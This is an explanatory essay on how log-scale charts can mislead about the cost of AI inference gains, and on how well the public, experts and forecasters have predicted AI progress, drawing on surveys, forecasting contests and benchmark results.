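In Forethought's *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart* (2025), Ord discusses two charts from OpenAI's o1 announcement that show scores on a mathematics test rising steadily with the compute used to train and run the model. But the horizontal axes are logarithmic, so each equal gain in score required multiplying the compute, and the axes have no numbers to show by how much. Ord contrasts them with charts of Moore's law, where a log scale on the vertical axis makes exponential progress look merely linear.

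A straight line on a log-x chart also doesn't show that a method is sophisticated. Ord cites *Large Language Monkeys*, an experiment in which researchers ran models up to thousands of times on the same problems and kept the best answers. This is brute force, yet the plotted scores formed a line that looked nearly straight on log-x charts between about 20% and 80%. He guesses that o1 does better than brute force, but says the published charts are little evidence of it. In a later essay, Ord plotted Claude 3.7 Sonnet's scores on hard mathematics problems against the logarithm of the amount of text it wrote, and again found a straight line.

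Suppose an AI system gains 15 percentage points on a test each time a user spends ten times as much per task. The last column of the table shows where each result falls on a linear cost axis 20 centimetres wide.

| Cost per task | Score | Extra cost of the last 15 points | Distance from the left |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 | 20% | | 0.2 mm |
| $10 | 35% | $9 | 2 mm |
| $100 | 50% | $90 | 2 cm |
| $1,000 | 65% | $900 | 20 cm |

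On a log cost axis, the four data points are evenly spaced and form a rising straight line. On the linear axis, the first three are crowded into the left-hand tenth of the chart. The line climbs almost vertically through them, then takes the remaining 18 centimetres to rise another 15 points. Someone who sees only the log chart might expect the next 15 points to cost about as much as the last 15, when they would cost another $9,000.

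Plotting the same results with cost on the vertical axis and score on the horizontal axis gives an ordinary exponential curve. People who underestimate exponential growth would then underestimate the cost of the next gain in score, and so expect too much progress from a given budget.

The log chart is still useful to a developer whose budget keeps multiplying. If spending grows tenfold a year, the score rises 15 points a year. If spending grows fivefold a year, the same gain takes 1.4 years. The chart misleads people who assume the line will continue without considering whether anyone can keep paying for that growth.

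### When falling prices make a step cheap

The best reply to Ord is that prices fall. If the cost of each result falls by a factor of four every year, a score that costs $1,000 today will cost about $16 in three years and about $1 in five. Someone who spends at most $1 per task would see the score rise by nine points a year. Falling prices turn logarithmic returns into steady progress at a constant cost, at least until the score nears its ceiling.

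Ord applied this calculation to OpenAI's o3, which scored 88% on a set of visual puzzles called ARC-AGI. Its most expensive version cost about $3,000 per puzzle, while an untrained person could solve one for about $3. He estimated that costs would fall fourfold a year, so this level of performance would become economical in about five years. He thought OpenAI had shown what people would be able to afford in 2030 rather than what a few months of progress had achieved.

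Ord (2025) noted in April 2025 that the estimated cost of a cheaper version of o3 had risen from $20 to $200 per task, and presumed that the cost of the more expensive version had also risen tenfold. The rise was a correction to an estimate, so it was weak evidence of how fast prices would fall, though Ord presented it as a reply to people who had told him the price would soon fall.

Costs fell much faster than Ord expected. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Aces Benchmarks, I Suppose* reports that this Google model scored 98% on the same puzzles for $0.52 per task, less than 1/5,000 of even the original estimate for o3. The model was available by March 2026, little more than a year after Ord's essay. This is only one test, and developers had good reason to concentrate on it, so costs may fall more slowly for other work.

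Lower prices move the line on a log-x chart to the left, but Ord thinks a steeper line or a higher ceiling is a better sign of progress. If the line in the example were steep enough that each 15-point gain took 3.2 times as much money instead of ten times, a score of 65% would cost about $32 instead of $1,000. The difference between a shifted line and a steeper or higher one matters most to people who want the best result available today, since they can't wait for the price to fall.

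High costs can also be worthwhile if a result is valuable enough. *Thoughts on Toby Ord's AI Scaling Series* suggests that logarithmic returns probably limit widespread use, but might not matter if a single $100,000 query could solve an open research problem that a $100 query couldn't. The essay leaves open whether spending more on a query can do this.

### What to check on an AI chart

None of these experiments tested people on charts of AI progress or directly tested how they read log-x charts. Menge's team left out charts with a single log axis to keep its survey manageable. But the experiments do suggest which questions suit a log axis and which suit a linear one.

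| Question | Most useful scale |
|---|---|
| How much did the quantity increase? | Linear vertical axis |
| Is it growing by a steady percentage? | Log vertical axis |
| Is a smaller quantity following the same path as a larger one? | Log vertical axis |
| How much more money will the next gain take? | Linear cost axis |
| What would a tenfold larger budget achieve? | Log cost axis |

Readers should check the numbers on both axes before looking at the shape of the line. If 1, 10 and 100 are equally spaced, the axis is logarithmic. If a compute axis has no numbers, as in OpenAI's o1 charts, readers can't tell whether the next gain would require twice as much compute or a hundred times as much.

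Readers should also check the unit and whether anything else changed between the points. In Tremlett and Ord's discussion thread, Ord told Ben West he wouldn't be surprised if METR's time horizons kept rising partly because developers spend more on running their systems. A chart of time horizons by release date doesn't show this spending.

When a percentage score is close to 100%, large improvements can look small. A rise from 98% to 99% is barely visible, although it halves the number of errors. Plotting the error rate on a log scale would make that improvement look as large as a fall in the error rate from 40% to 20%.

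Error bars look deceptively short on a log scale that covers a wide range. METR's interval for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours. It takes up a fifth of the chart's height on a log axis from one second to 100 hours, but three fifths on a linear axis from zero to 100 hours.

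## What the public, experts and forecasters predicted, and what happened

The experiments on savings, epidemics and charts show that people underestimate exponential growth, but they don't show that this is why AI surprises people. To test that explanation, researchers need predictions about AI that people made before the results were known.

### What the public knew in 2017

In his doctoral dissertation, *Unaware or Unaccepting*, Meikle (2018) expected Americans to underestimate AI because of exponential growth bias. In September 2017, he asked 213 people in an online survey when computers or robots would be able to do each of twelve tasks, or had already done it. He counted four of the tasks as already done.

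| Task | Year done, according to Meikle | Median answer | Answered "never" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beat a human at matching images | 2015 | 2020 | 10% |
| Identify types of cancer in patients | 2016 | 2030 | 15% |
| Beat a professional at poker | 2017 | 2020 | 7% |
| Scan legal documents for errors | 2017 | 2020 | 5% |

For each of these achievements, at least half the participants said it was still in the future or would never happen. They were mistaken about what AI had already done, and knowing the result of a poker tournament held earlier that year doesn't require extrapolating a trend. People who don't follow AI news would give the same answers whether or not they understand compound growth.

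Meikle's list of finished tasks is also debatable. For cancer, he cites IBM's Watson choosing the same treatments as doctors in 99% of cases, but choosing treatments is different from identifying types of cancer. A participant who imagined a computer reliably identifying cancer types in ordinary hospitals could sensibly have answered 2030.

In a second study, Meikle asked 388 people when human-level AI would arrive, and compared their answers with those in two older surveys of experts. Meikle asked some participants about AI that could do most human jobs as well as a typical person, and the others about a computer that could pass for human in an hour of typed conversation (a version of the Turing test).

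| Event and probability | Public, 2017 | Experts, 2009–2013 |
|---|---|---|
| AI that can do most jobs, 50% | 2040 | 2045 |
| AI that can do most jobs, 90% | 2055 | 2075 |
| Passing the one-hour Turing test, 50% | 2030 | 2040 |
| Passing the one-hour Turing test, 90% | 2050 | 2075 |

Meikle predicted that the public would give later dates than the experts, but it gave earlier ones. The comparison is rough, because the experts answered at least four years earlier and one group was 21 people at a single conference. He also didn't have the experts' individual answers, so he couldn't test whether the differences were due to chance. Still, if people simply imagined AI improving in a straight line, we would expect them to underestimate its future abilities as well as its present ones.

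Meikle's third study tested compounding by asking 455 people to guess, without calculating, what $1 in a bank would be worth after 20 and 40 years at yearly returns from 10% to 500%. At 10%, the median error after 20 years was $3.73, or 55% of the correct $6.73. At 100%, it was about 98% of the correct answer of just over $1 million. This confirms that people find fast growth harder to judge. The study can't show that AI capability compounds, because a bank deposit does so by definition, and it can't show that people who misjudge interest also misjudge AI.

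### Whether people reject what they don't want

Meikle's other explanation is *motivated reasoning*, the tendency to reach conclusions one would like to be true. In his fourth study, 802 people chose how much more intelligent humans are than computers, or the reverse, and how fast computers improve each year. The survey then showed them what their answers implied for 50 years later. For example, someone who thought humans were 1,000 times more intelligent and computers improved by 50% a year was told that computers would become about 600,000 times more intelligent than humans.

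Half the participants answered the same questions about chimpanzees. On a seven-point scale, people agreed slightly less with the implication about humans (4.29) than with the one about chimpanzees (4.54). The gap was larger among those who had chosen growth of at least 50% a year (4.31 for humans and 4.89 for chimpanzees).

Pride might explain the gap, but so might a belief that human abilities are harder to match, regardless of the calculated result. Doubting that result can also be reasonable, because few people have a clear idea of what "600,000 times more intelligent" means, and 50 years is a long time for any growth rate to last.

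The remaining studies have a similar problem. In one, people agreed less with predictions that came with a bad consequence (3.66) than with the same predictions alone (4.16). But someone can believe that computers will do most human tasks by 2060 and still doubt that this will cause mass unemployment. In the other, people were less willing to accept that computers would take over or help with essentially all jobs when the growth rate was high. But the high-growth version gave a date of 2055 and the linear-growth version gave 4516, so people who agreed more with the linear version were agreeing to a date almost 2,500 years later. Meikle also predicted that unwelcome consequences would worsen exponential growth bias, but found no clear evidence of this.

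*Unaware and Unaccepting* (Meikle and Bonner, 2024) is a later version of this research. According to the University of Kansas press release *People underestimate AI capabilities due to ‘exponential growth bias,’ study finds*, its two experiments found that people reject the unwelcome implications of rapid progress even when they predicted the growth rate themselves. The press release also contains an error that shows how a large mistake about exponential growth can be easy to miss, even in an article on the subject. It quotes Meikle as saying that a penny doubled 64 times comes to more than $184 billion, but the correct figure is about $184 quadrillion, a million times as much. Roughly $184 billion would take only 44 doublings.

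### Contests to predict test scores

Professional forecasters give a better test, because they had money or reputations at stake and someone checked their answers. In August 2021, Jacob Steinhardt's research group at Berkeley funded a contest on the forecasting platform Hypermind, with a $5,000 prize pool for each question. Forecasters predicted the best AI score on each of four benchmarks for June of each year from 2022 to 2025. *AI forecasting one year in* (Steinhardt, 2022) compared the predictions for June 2022 with the results.

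| Test | Forecast for June 2022 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU (school and professional exams) | 57.1% | about 68% |
| Something Something v2 (recognising actions in videos) | 73.0% | somewhat higher |
| Adversarial CIFAR-10 (recognising images altered to fool AI) | 70.4% | somewhat lower |

The forecasters underestimated progress on three tests and overestimated it on the fourth. Their largest error was on MATH, where the best score in 2021 had been 6.9%. Measured in log-odds, they expected about a quarter of the improvement that occurred.

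The timing exaggerates this failure. Google published the 50.3% score, achieved by its Minerva model, on the day the question closed. The previous record was about 7%, so the same forecast would have been too high a day earlier. The possibility of such a jump is a good reason to give a wide range, but the Hypermind forecasters didn't. The result fell far out in the tail of their predictions, partly because the website limited how wide a range they could enter.

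That limit can't be the whole explanation. Steinhardt also paid about $2,500 for a forecast from Samotsvety, a group with a good track record that wasn't subject to the limit. Samotsvety gave roughly a three-in-four chance that the best MATH score would still be below 50.3% in 2026. A commenter suggested that forecasters should have looked at how quickly scores rose on other new tests, such as LAMBADA, where the best score went from 7.3% to 49% within a year.

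Steinhardt suspected that the typical AI researcher would have done even worse, but he had only anecdotes as evidence, such as being told that MATH was pointless because it was so far beyond what AI could do. He therefore registered his own forecasts in July 2022. *AI forecasting two years in* (2023) reports that the MATH and MMLU results both fell well within his ranges. The best MATH score, 69.6%, was slightly below his median forecast, and the MMLU result was somewhat above his median for that benchmark. Forecasters on the website Metaculus did about as well, while Hypermind's forecasts were again far too low on MMLU.

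Steinhardt had noticed in advance that the MMLU forecast was too low. Hypermind's median for 2023 was 72.5%, but he estimated that combining two existing methods would give 74.2%. This took knowledge of what researchers could already do, not better intuitions about exponential growth.

### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a four-month tournament with 89 experts and 80 *superforecasters*, people with excellent records on general questions. Participants tried to predict accurately and to persuade each other. At first, the superforecasters gave a 95% chance that the best MATH score in 2024 would be below 55%. The best score passed 55% by mid-2023. AI experts did better, and their median forecast was 80% by the end of the tournament.

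Steinhardt ranked himself and Metaculus first, followed by the tournament's AI experts, its superforecasters and the Hypermind forecasters. He based the ranking on only two tests, and since the tournament had asked about 2024 and not 2023, he judged its participants partly by whether newer Metaculus forecasts agreed with them. The ranking still suggests that knowledge of AI helped, though some of the AI experts may simply have heard about Minerva before they answered.

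The participants also forecast the inputs to AI. Hadshar, writing with the Forecasting Research Institute, compared their answers with the assumptions in an Epoch AI model that extrapolated past trends.

| Quantity | Superforecasters | Experts | Epoch AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute cost of the largest training run | $35 million (2024) | $60 million (2024) | $60 million (2023) |
| Growth in that cost per year | 6–11% | 6–20% | 34–91% |
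| Yearly efficiency gain from better methods | 1.2–1.6x | 1.4–1.7x | 1.6–4.5x |

The growth rates matter much more than the starting costs. Over ten years, growth of 6–11% a year multiplies spending by about two or three, while growth of 34–91% multiplies it by 19 to more than 600. Hadshar inferred the forecasters' growth rates from predictions for 2024 and 2050, so they may have expected fast growth followed by a long plateau. The question about better methods covered only image recognition and relied on a list of results that its maintainers rarely updated. The table therefore doesn't show exactly what the forecasters expected for language models in the 2020s.

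Their estimates for 2024 are easier to check. OpenAI has said it spent about $100 million to train GPT-4, which came out in March 2023. Both groups' median estimates for the end of 2024 were below that amount.

The forecasters also explained their reasoning, which is rare. One team correctly calculated that if image-recognition efficiency kept improving at its rate since 2012, it would reach 9,768 times its 2012 level by 2030. Some forecasters rejected this extrapolation because such fast growth "usually" returns to the average. On spending, forecasters argued that training costs had been stuck near $10 million for years, that technology companies were cutting budgets, and that DeepMind's Chinchilla results implied a shortage of text. Several of these arguments turned out to be wrong or premature, but they concerned whether growth would continue, and the forecasters making them knew how to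 calculate compound growth.

Hadshar got a result similar to that of Meikle's fourth study by putting the forecasters' own inputs into Epoch AI's model. With the superforecasters' inputs, the model gave a 53% chance that AI would make the world economy grow by more than 15% in a single year by 2070. With the experts' inputs, it gave 65%. When asked directly, the superforecasters gave 3.75% and the experts 16%. They might have disliked the conclusion or doubted the model, which assumes that enough effective compute will transform the economy.

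### Predictions about the cost of progress

In *AI and Compute* (2022), Lohn and Musser, two researchers at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, argued that the growth in training compute could not last long. They were referring to the rate OpenAI had estimated in 2018, a doubling every 3.4 months, or more than elevenfold growth a year. That pace did end. But they also noted that one of the largest models of 2020 used 600,000 times as much compute as a famous model from 2012, an average of 5.3-fold growth a year. Compute for the largest language models has since grown at almost the same rate, so anyone who took their warning to mean that growth would soon stop would have been mistaken.

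In *Scaling AI*, Lohn (2023) extrapolated from OpenAI's chart of coding success against training compute to estimate how success would rise with spending. He assumed that GPT-4 had cost $100 million and projected that a $10 million model would write a working program 64% of the time, a $100 million model 74%, and even a trillion-dollar model only about 91%.

When Lohn wrote, the record on this coding test was already 94.4%, set by developers who had found a better way of using GPT-4. He estimated that reaching that score through scale alone would have cost over a quadrillion dollars, and he cited this as evidence that ingenuity can achieve more than spending. Anyone using his curve to predict the best score would therefore have been wrong even before his report came out.

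The two figures aren't fully comparable, because the curve covers only 23 fairly easy problems and the record covers the whole test. OpenAI's measure also averages the logarithms of the pass rates. If a model solves one problem every time and another 25% of the time, its ordinary average is 62.5%, but converting the average logarithm back to a percentage gives 50%. Lohn's percentages therefore understate how often a model's programs worked on average.

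Lohn also argued that compute growth was slowing and companies were becoming reluctant to spend more. He estimated that training GPT-4 had taken between 1.4 × 10²⁵ and 4.1 × 10²⁵ operations. Grok 4, released 28 months later, used 12 to 35 times as much, so compute grew about three- to fivefold a year. That was slower than in much of the 2010s, as he expected, but it does not suggest that companies had become reluctant to spend more.

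### The Forecasting Research Institute's panel

The Forecasting Research Institute has since set up a larger panel, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which regularly asks experts, superforecasters and members of the public about AI. In its first results, published in 2025, experts expected much faster progress than the public. Meikle found the opposite, but the panel gives a better comparison because the groups answered the same questions at about the same time.

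The institute said in 2026 that recent benchmark results suggested its median expert was also substantially underestimating progress.

One question in the first survey attracted a lot of criticism. It described slow, moderate and rapid progress by the end of 2030 and asked which scenario would best match reality. In the "slow" scenario, AI could do roughly half of all freelance software jobs that take an experienced person about eight hours, and household robots could make coffee and load a dishwasher. Anyone who expected less still had to choose "slow", so the label may have encouraged people to think of large advances as the minimum. A researcher at the institute replied that the question asked only for the best match, and that some respondents thought the slow scenario had already happened.

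The institute also misreported the answers. It had asked what share of the panel would choose each scenario in 2030, but presented the average answer for rapid progress, 23%, as the probability of that scenario. Someone who is certain that 23% of the panel will choose "rapid" and the rest "moderate" would answer 23%, even though they see no chance that most of the panel will choose "rapid". The institute corrected its report after critics pointed out the error.

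Wording can greatly affect answers about unlikely events. In an earlier survey by the institute, the median estimate of the chance of human extinction by 2100 was 5% when people answered with a percentage, but 1 in 15 million when they answered in the form "1 in X" and saw examples of other rare events. Beliefs about AI growth can't explain a difference that large, so a survey's results can change even if people haven't changed their minds.

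METR worked with the institute on a small pilot survey about whether AI could speed up its own development. Eight experts gave a median 20% chance, and ten superforecasters 8%, that effective compute would grow as much in some two-year period before 2029 as it had in the six years from 2018 to 2024. In the survey, this counted as a threefold acceleration. Tripling the speed of exponential growth means cubing the yearly factor, so if effective compute grew twelvefold a year from 2018 to 2024, it would have to grow 12³-fold, or 1,728-fold, in each of the two years.

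The two groups gave similar estimates, 20.5% and 18%, once they imagined AI outperforming people on month-long research projects. But the experts still gave a median probability of over 18% to each of four extreme consequences, such as world energy use doubling in a year, while the superforecasters gave each less than 0.5%. The groups apparently disagreed more about the effects of rapid AI progress than about how fast AI would improve.

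### Forecasts that ran ahead

Specialists have also expected progress too soon. In a pilot survey for his dissertation, Meikle asked 100 people when self-driving cars would drive 90% of the miles in the United States, and their median answer was 2055. Stuart Russell, an AI professor and textbook author who considered himself more pessimistic than most experts, told Meikle it probably wouldn't happen until 2025 or 2030. Meikle used this to illustrate how the public underestimates technology. However, 2025 has passed with self-driving cars nowhere near 90%, and the public's estimate may turn out to be closer.

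*AI 2027*, a scenario published by the AI Futures Project in April 2025, describes AI automating AI research in 2027, followed by very rapid progress. When the project graded the scenario's predictions for 2025, it found that measured progress had gone at about 65% of the predicted pace. In the scenario, AI surpasses the best human programmers in March 2027, 23 months after publication. At 65% of the predicted pace, that would take 35 months and happen around March 2028. The delay would be only about a year because the event was predicted for the near future.

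Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, written with the AI Futures Project, analyses a broader survey on similar questions. One participant expected AI companies' combined annualised revenue to rise from about $4.5 billion to $17 billion in 2025, but the organisers recorded $30.5 billion. Some of this error may come from the organisers' starting figure, which could have been almost $2 billion too low. The same participant overestimated how much the public would care about AI.

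Predicted dates for general AI have moved both earlier and later. In 2020, Metaculus forecasters thought it was about 50 years away. By December 2024, their median date was 2031, but by July 2026 it was October 2032, even though test scores had risen very quickly in those 19 months. Another Metaculus question, with an easier definition of general AI, had a median of August 2028. The Forecasting Research Institute's experts gave a median of 2050, assuming that general AI arrives before 2100. Their much more demanding definition required AI to outperform 90% of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. Because the definitions differ, these dates alone don't show who is more optimistic.

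Forecasters can overcorrect after a mistake. In Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026*, an AI researcher writes that by early March, her January forecast for the 50% time horizon at the end of 2026 already looked clearly too low. In *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, she guessed that it would be over 100 hours by the end of the year. METR's latest update puts GPT-6 Astra, released in September, at about a working week. If that means 40 hours and the time horizon doubles every 3.6 months, it will reach 100 hours in late January 2027. Her revised guess could therefore be slightly too high, though METR has changed its tasks since she made it.

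The models of early 2026 surprised other specialists too. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* describes how two consecutive rounds of new models exceeded its author's expectations. These specialists follow AI for a living and know the growth rates well, so unfamiliarity with exponentials probably doesn't explain their surprise.

### Schrittwieser's essay

In his September 2025 essay *Failing to Understand the Exponential, Again*, Julian Schrittwieser compared talk of an AI slowdown to the early dismissal of Covid-19. His evidence was METR's time horizons and scores on GDPval, OpenAI's test of work tasks.

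People who judge AI by whether the latest chatbot feels better than the last one can miss rapid progress, just as a person who looks only at their own town during an epidemic can miss rapid growth elsewhere. In *Exponentially counterintuitive*, Kucharski suggests that people write down what they expect and compare it with what happens, and wonders how much better the debate about Covid-19 would have been if politicians and commentators had done this.

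The comparison is weaker as an argument that AI progress will continue. A virus spreads unless people do something to stop it, whereas training compute grows only if companies keep finding more money, chips and electricity. The growth in Covid-19 cases also slowed when people changed their behaviour, so someone who had extended the early curve for several months would have been badly wrong. Few people had reason to dispute what counted as a Covid-19 case or that the number of patients was rising, but people can reasonably disagree about whether a longer time horizon means more useful work. Critics could also distrust the time-horizon trend because it was based on so few tasks. *How to game the METR plot* points out that only 14 of METR's tasks took people between one and four hours, the range that mattered most in 2025.

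Schrittwieser deserves credit for giving dates. He made three forecasts:

1. By mid-2026, models will be able to work by themselves for a full day of eight hours.
2. Before the end of 2026, at least one model will match human experts across many industries.
3. By the end of 2027, models will frequently outperform experts on many tasks.

The first one needed a somewhat faster trend than METR's long-run average. At the time, METR estimated GPT-5's time horizon at about two and a quarter hours, so eight hours was 1.8 doublings away. GPT-5's successors would reach eight hours in late August 2026 if the doubling time were seven months, and in mid-March 2026 if it were four.

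Schrittwieser didn't give a success rate for his forecast, so his supporters and critics can both claim to be right. If succeeding half the time is enough, the forecast probably came true early. In February 2026, METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at that success rate to be about 12 hours, though the estimate was noisy. At an 80% success rate, the same model's time horizon was only a little over an hour. In October 2026, OpenAI's agents completed just 35% of the company's four- to eight-hour research tasks.

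His second forecast depends even more on what counts as success. It looks accurate when judged by GDPval, where a curve fitted to the scores had reached 87% by March 2026. But Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026) argues that predicting job automation from benchmarks is fundamentally flawed, and uses GDPval as its main example, even though hundreds of experts helped make the tasks realistic. If the forecast means that employers could hand experts' work to a model, OpenAI's low success rates on its own research are evidence against it. The third forecast can't be checked yet.

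Schrittwieser works for Anthropic, so motivated reasoning could affect him too. People who build AI may want to believe that it won't stall, just as people who fear it may want to believe that it will. We can't judge from these motives which forecast is more accurate.

### Telling the explanations apart

A forecast that is too low can come from ignorance of current systems, an error in compounding, motivated reasoning or reasonable doubt that growth will continue. The final number often can't distinguish them. Suppose the best AI system has a 12-hour time horizon that doubles every four months. After two years and six doublings, it would be 768 hours. Four people might all predict much less, for different reasons:

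- Ana thinks the current time horizon is one hour. She doubles it correctly six times and predicts 64 hours.
- Ben knows the current time horizon and the doubling time, but adds 12 hours every four months. He predicts 84 hours.
- Carla calculates 768 hours, then realises that this would threaten her job and decides that the true figure must be about 100.
- David expects a chip shortage to lengthen the doubling time to eight months after the first year. He predicts about 270 hours.

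Ana and Ben give similar answers, but Ana needs more recent information and Ben needs help with arithmetic. David might be the most accurate of the four. The test for exponential growth bias suggested earlier would distinguish most of these people if it also included a question about the current level. Researchers could identify Carla by asking the same questions about a topic nobody has strong feelings about. None of the AI surveys described here included all of these questions.

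The evidence supports some explanations for wrong forecasts more than others. Ignorance of current systems is consistent with Meikle's list of finished tasks and Hypermind's second mistake on MMLU. It may also explain why the public expected less progress than experts in 2025. People often misjudge compound growth when they guess the value of a bank deposit, but no study here shows that this caused a wrong forecast of AI. Meikle's experiments provide some support for motivated reasoning, but the effects were small and had other possible explanations.

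Reasonable doubt that growth would continue is the best-documented cause of low forecasts among professionals, because the tournament's participants wrote down their reasons. They knew what continued growth would imply but expected growth to slow. Being wrong about spending in the 2020s doesn't make their doubts irrational. Samotsvety's forecast for MATH failed because of a sudden jump, which a smooth exponential wouldn't have predicted either.
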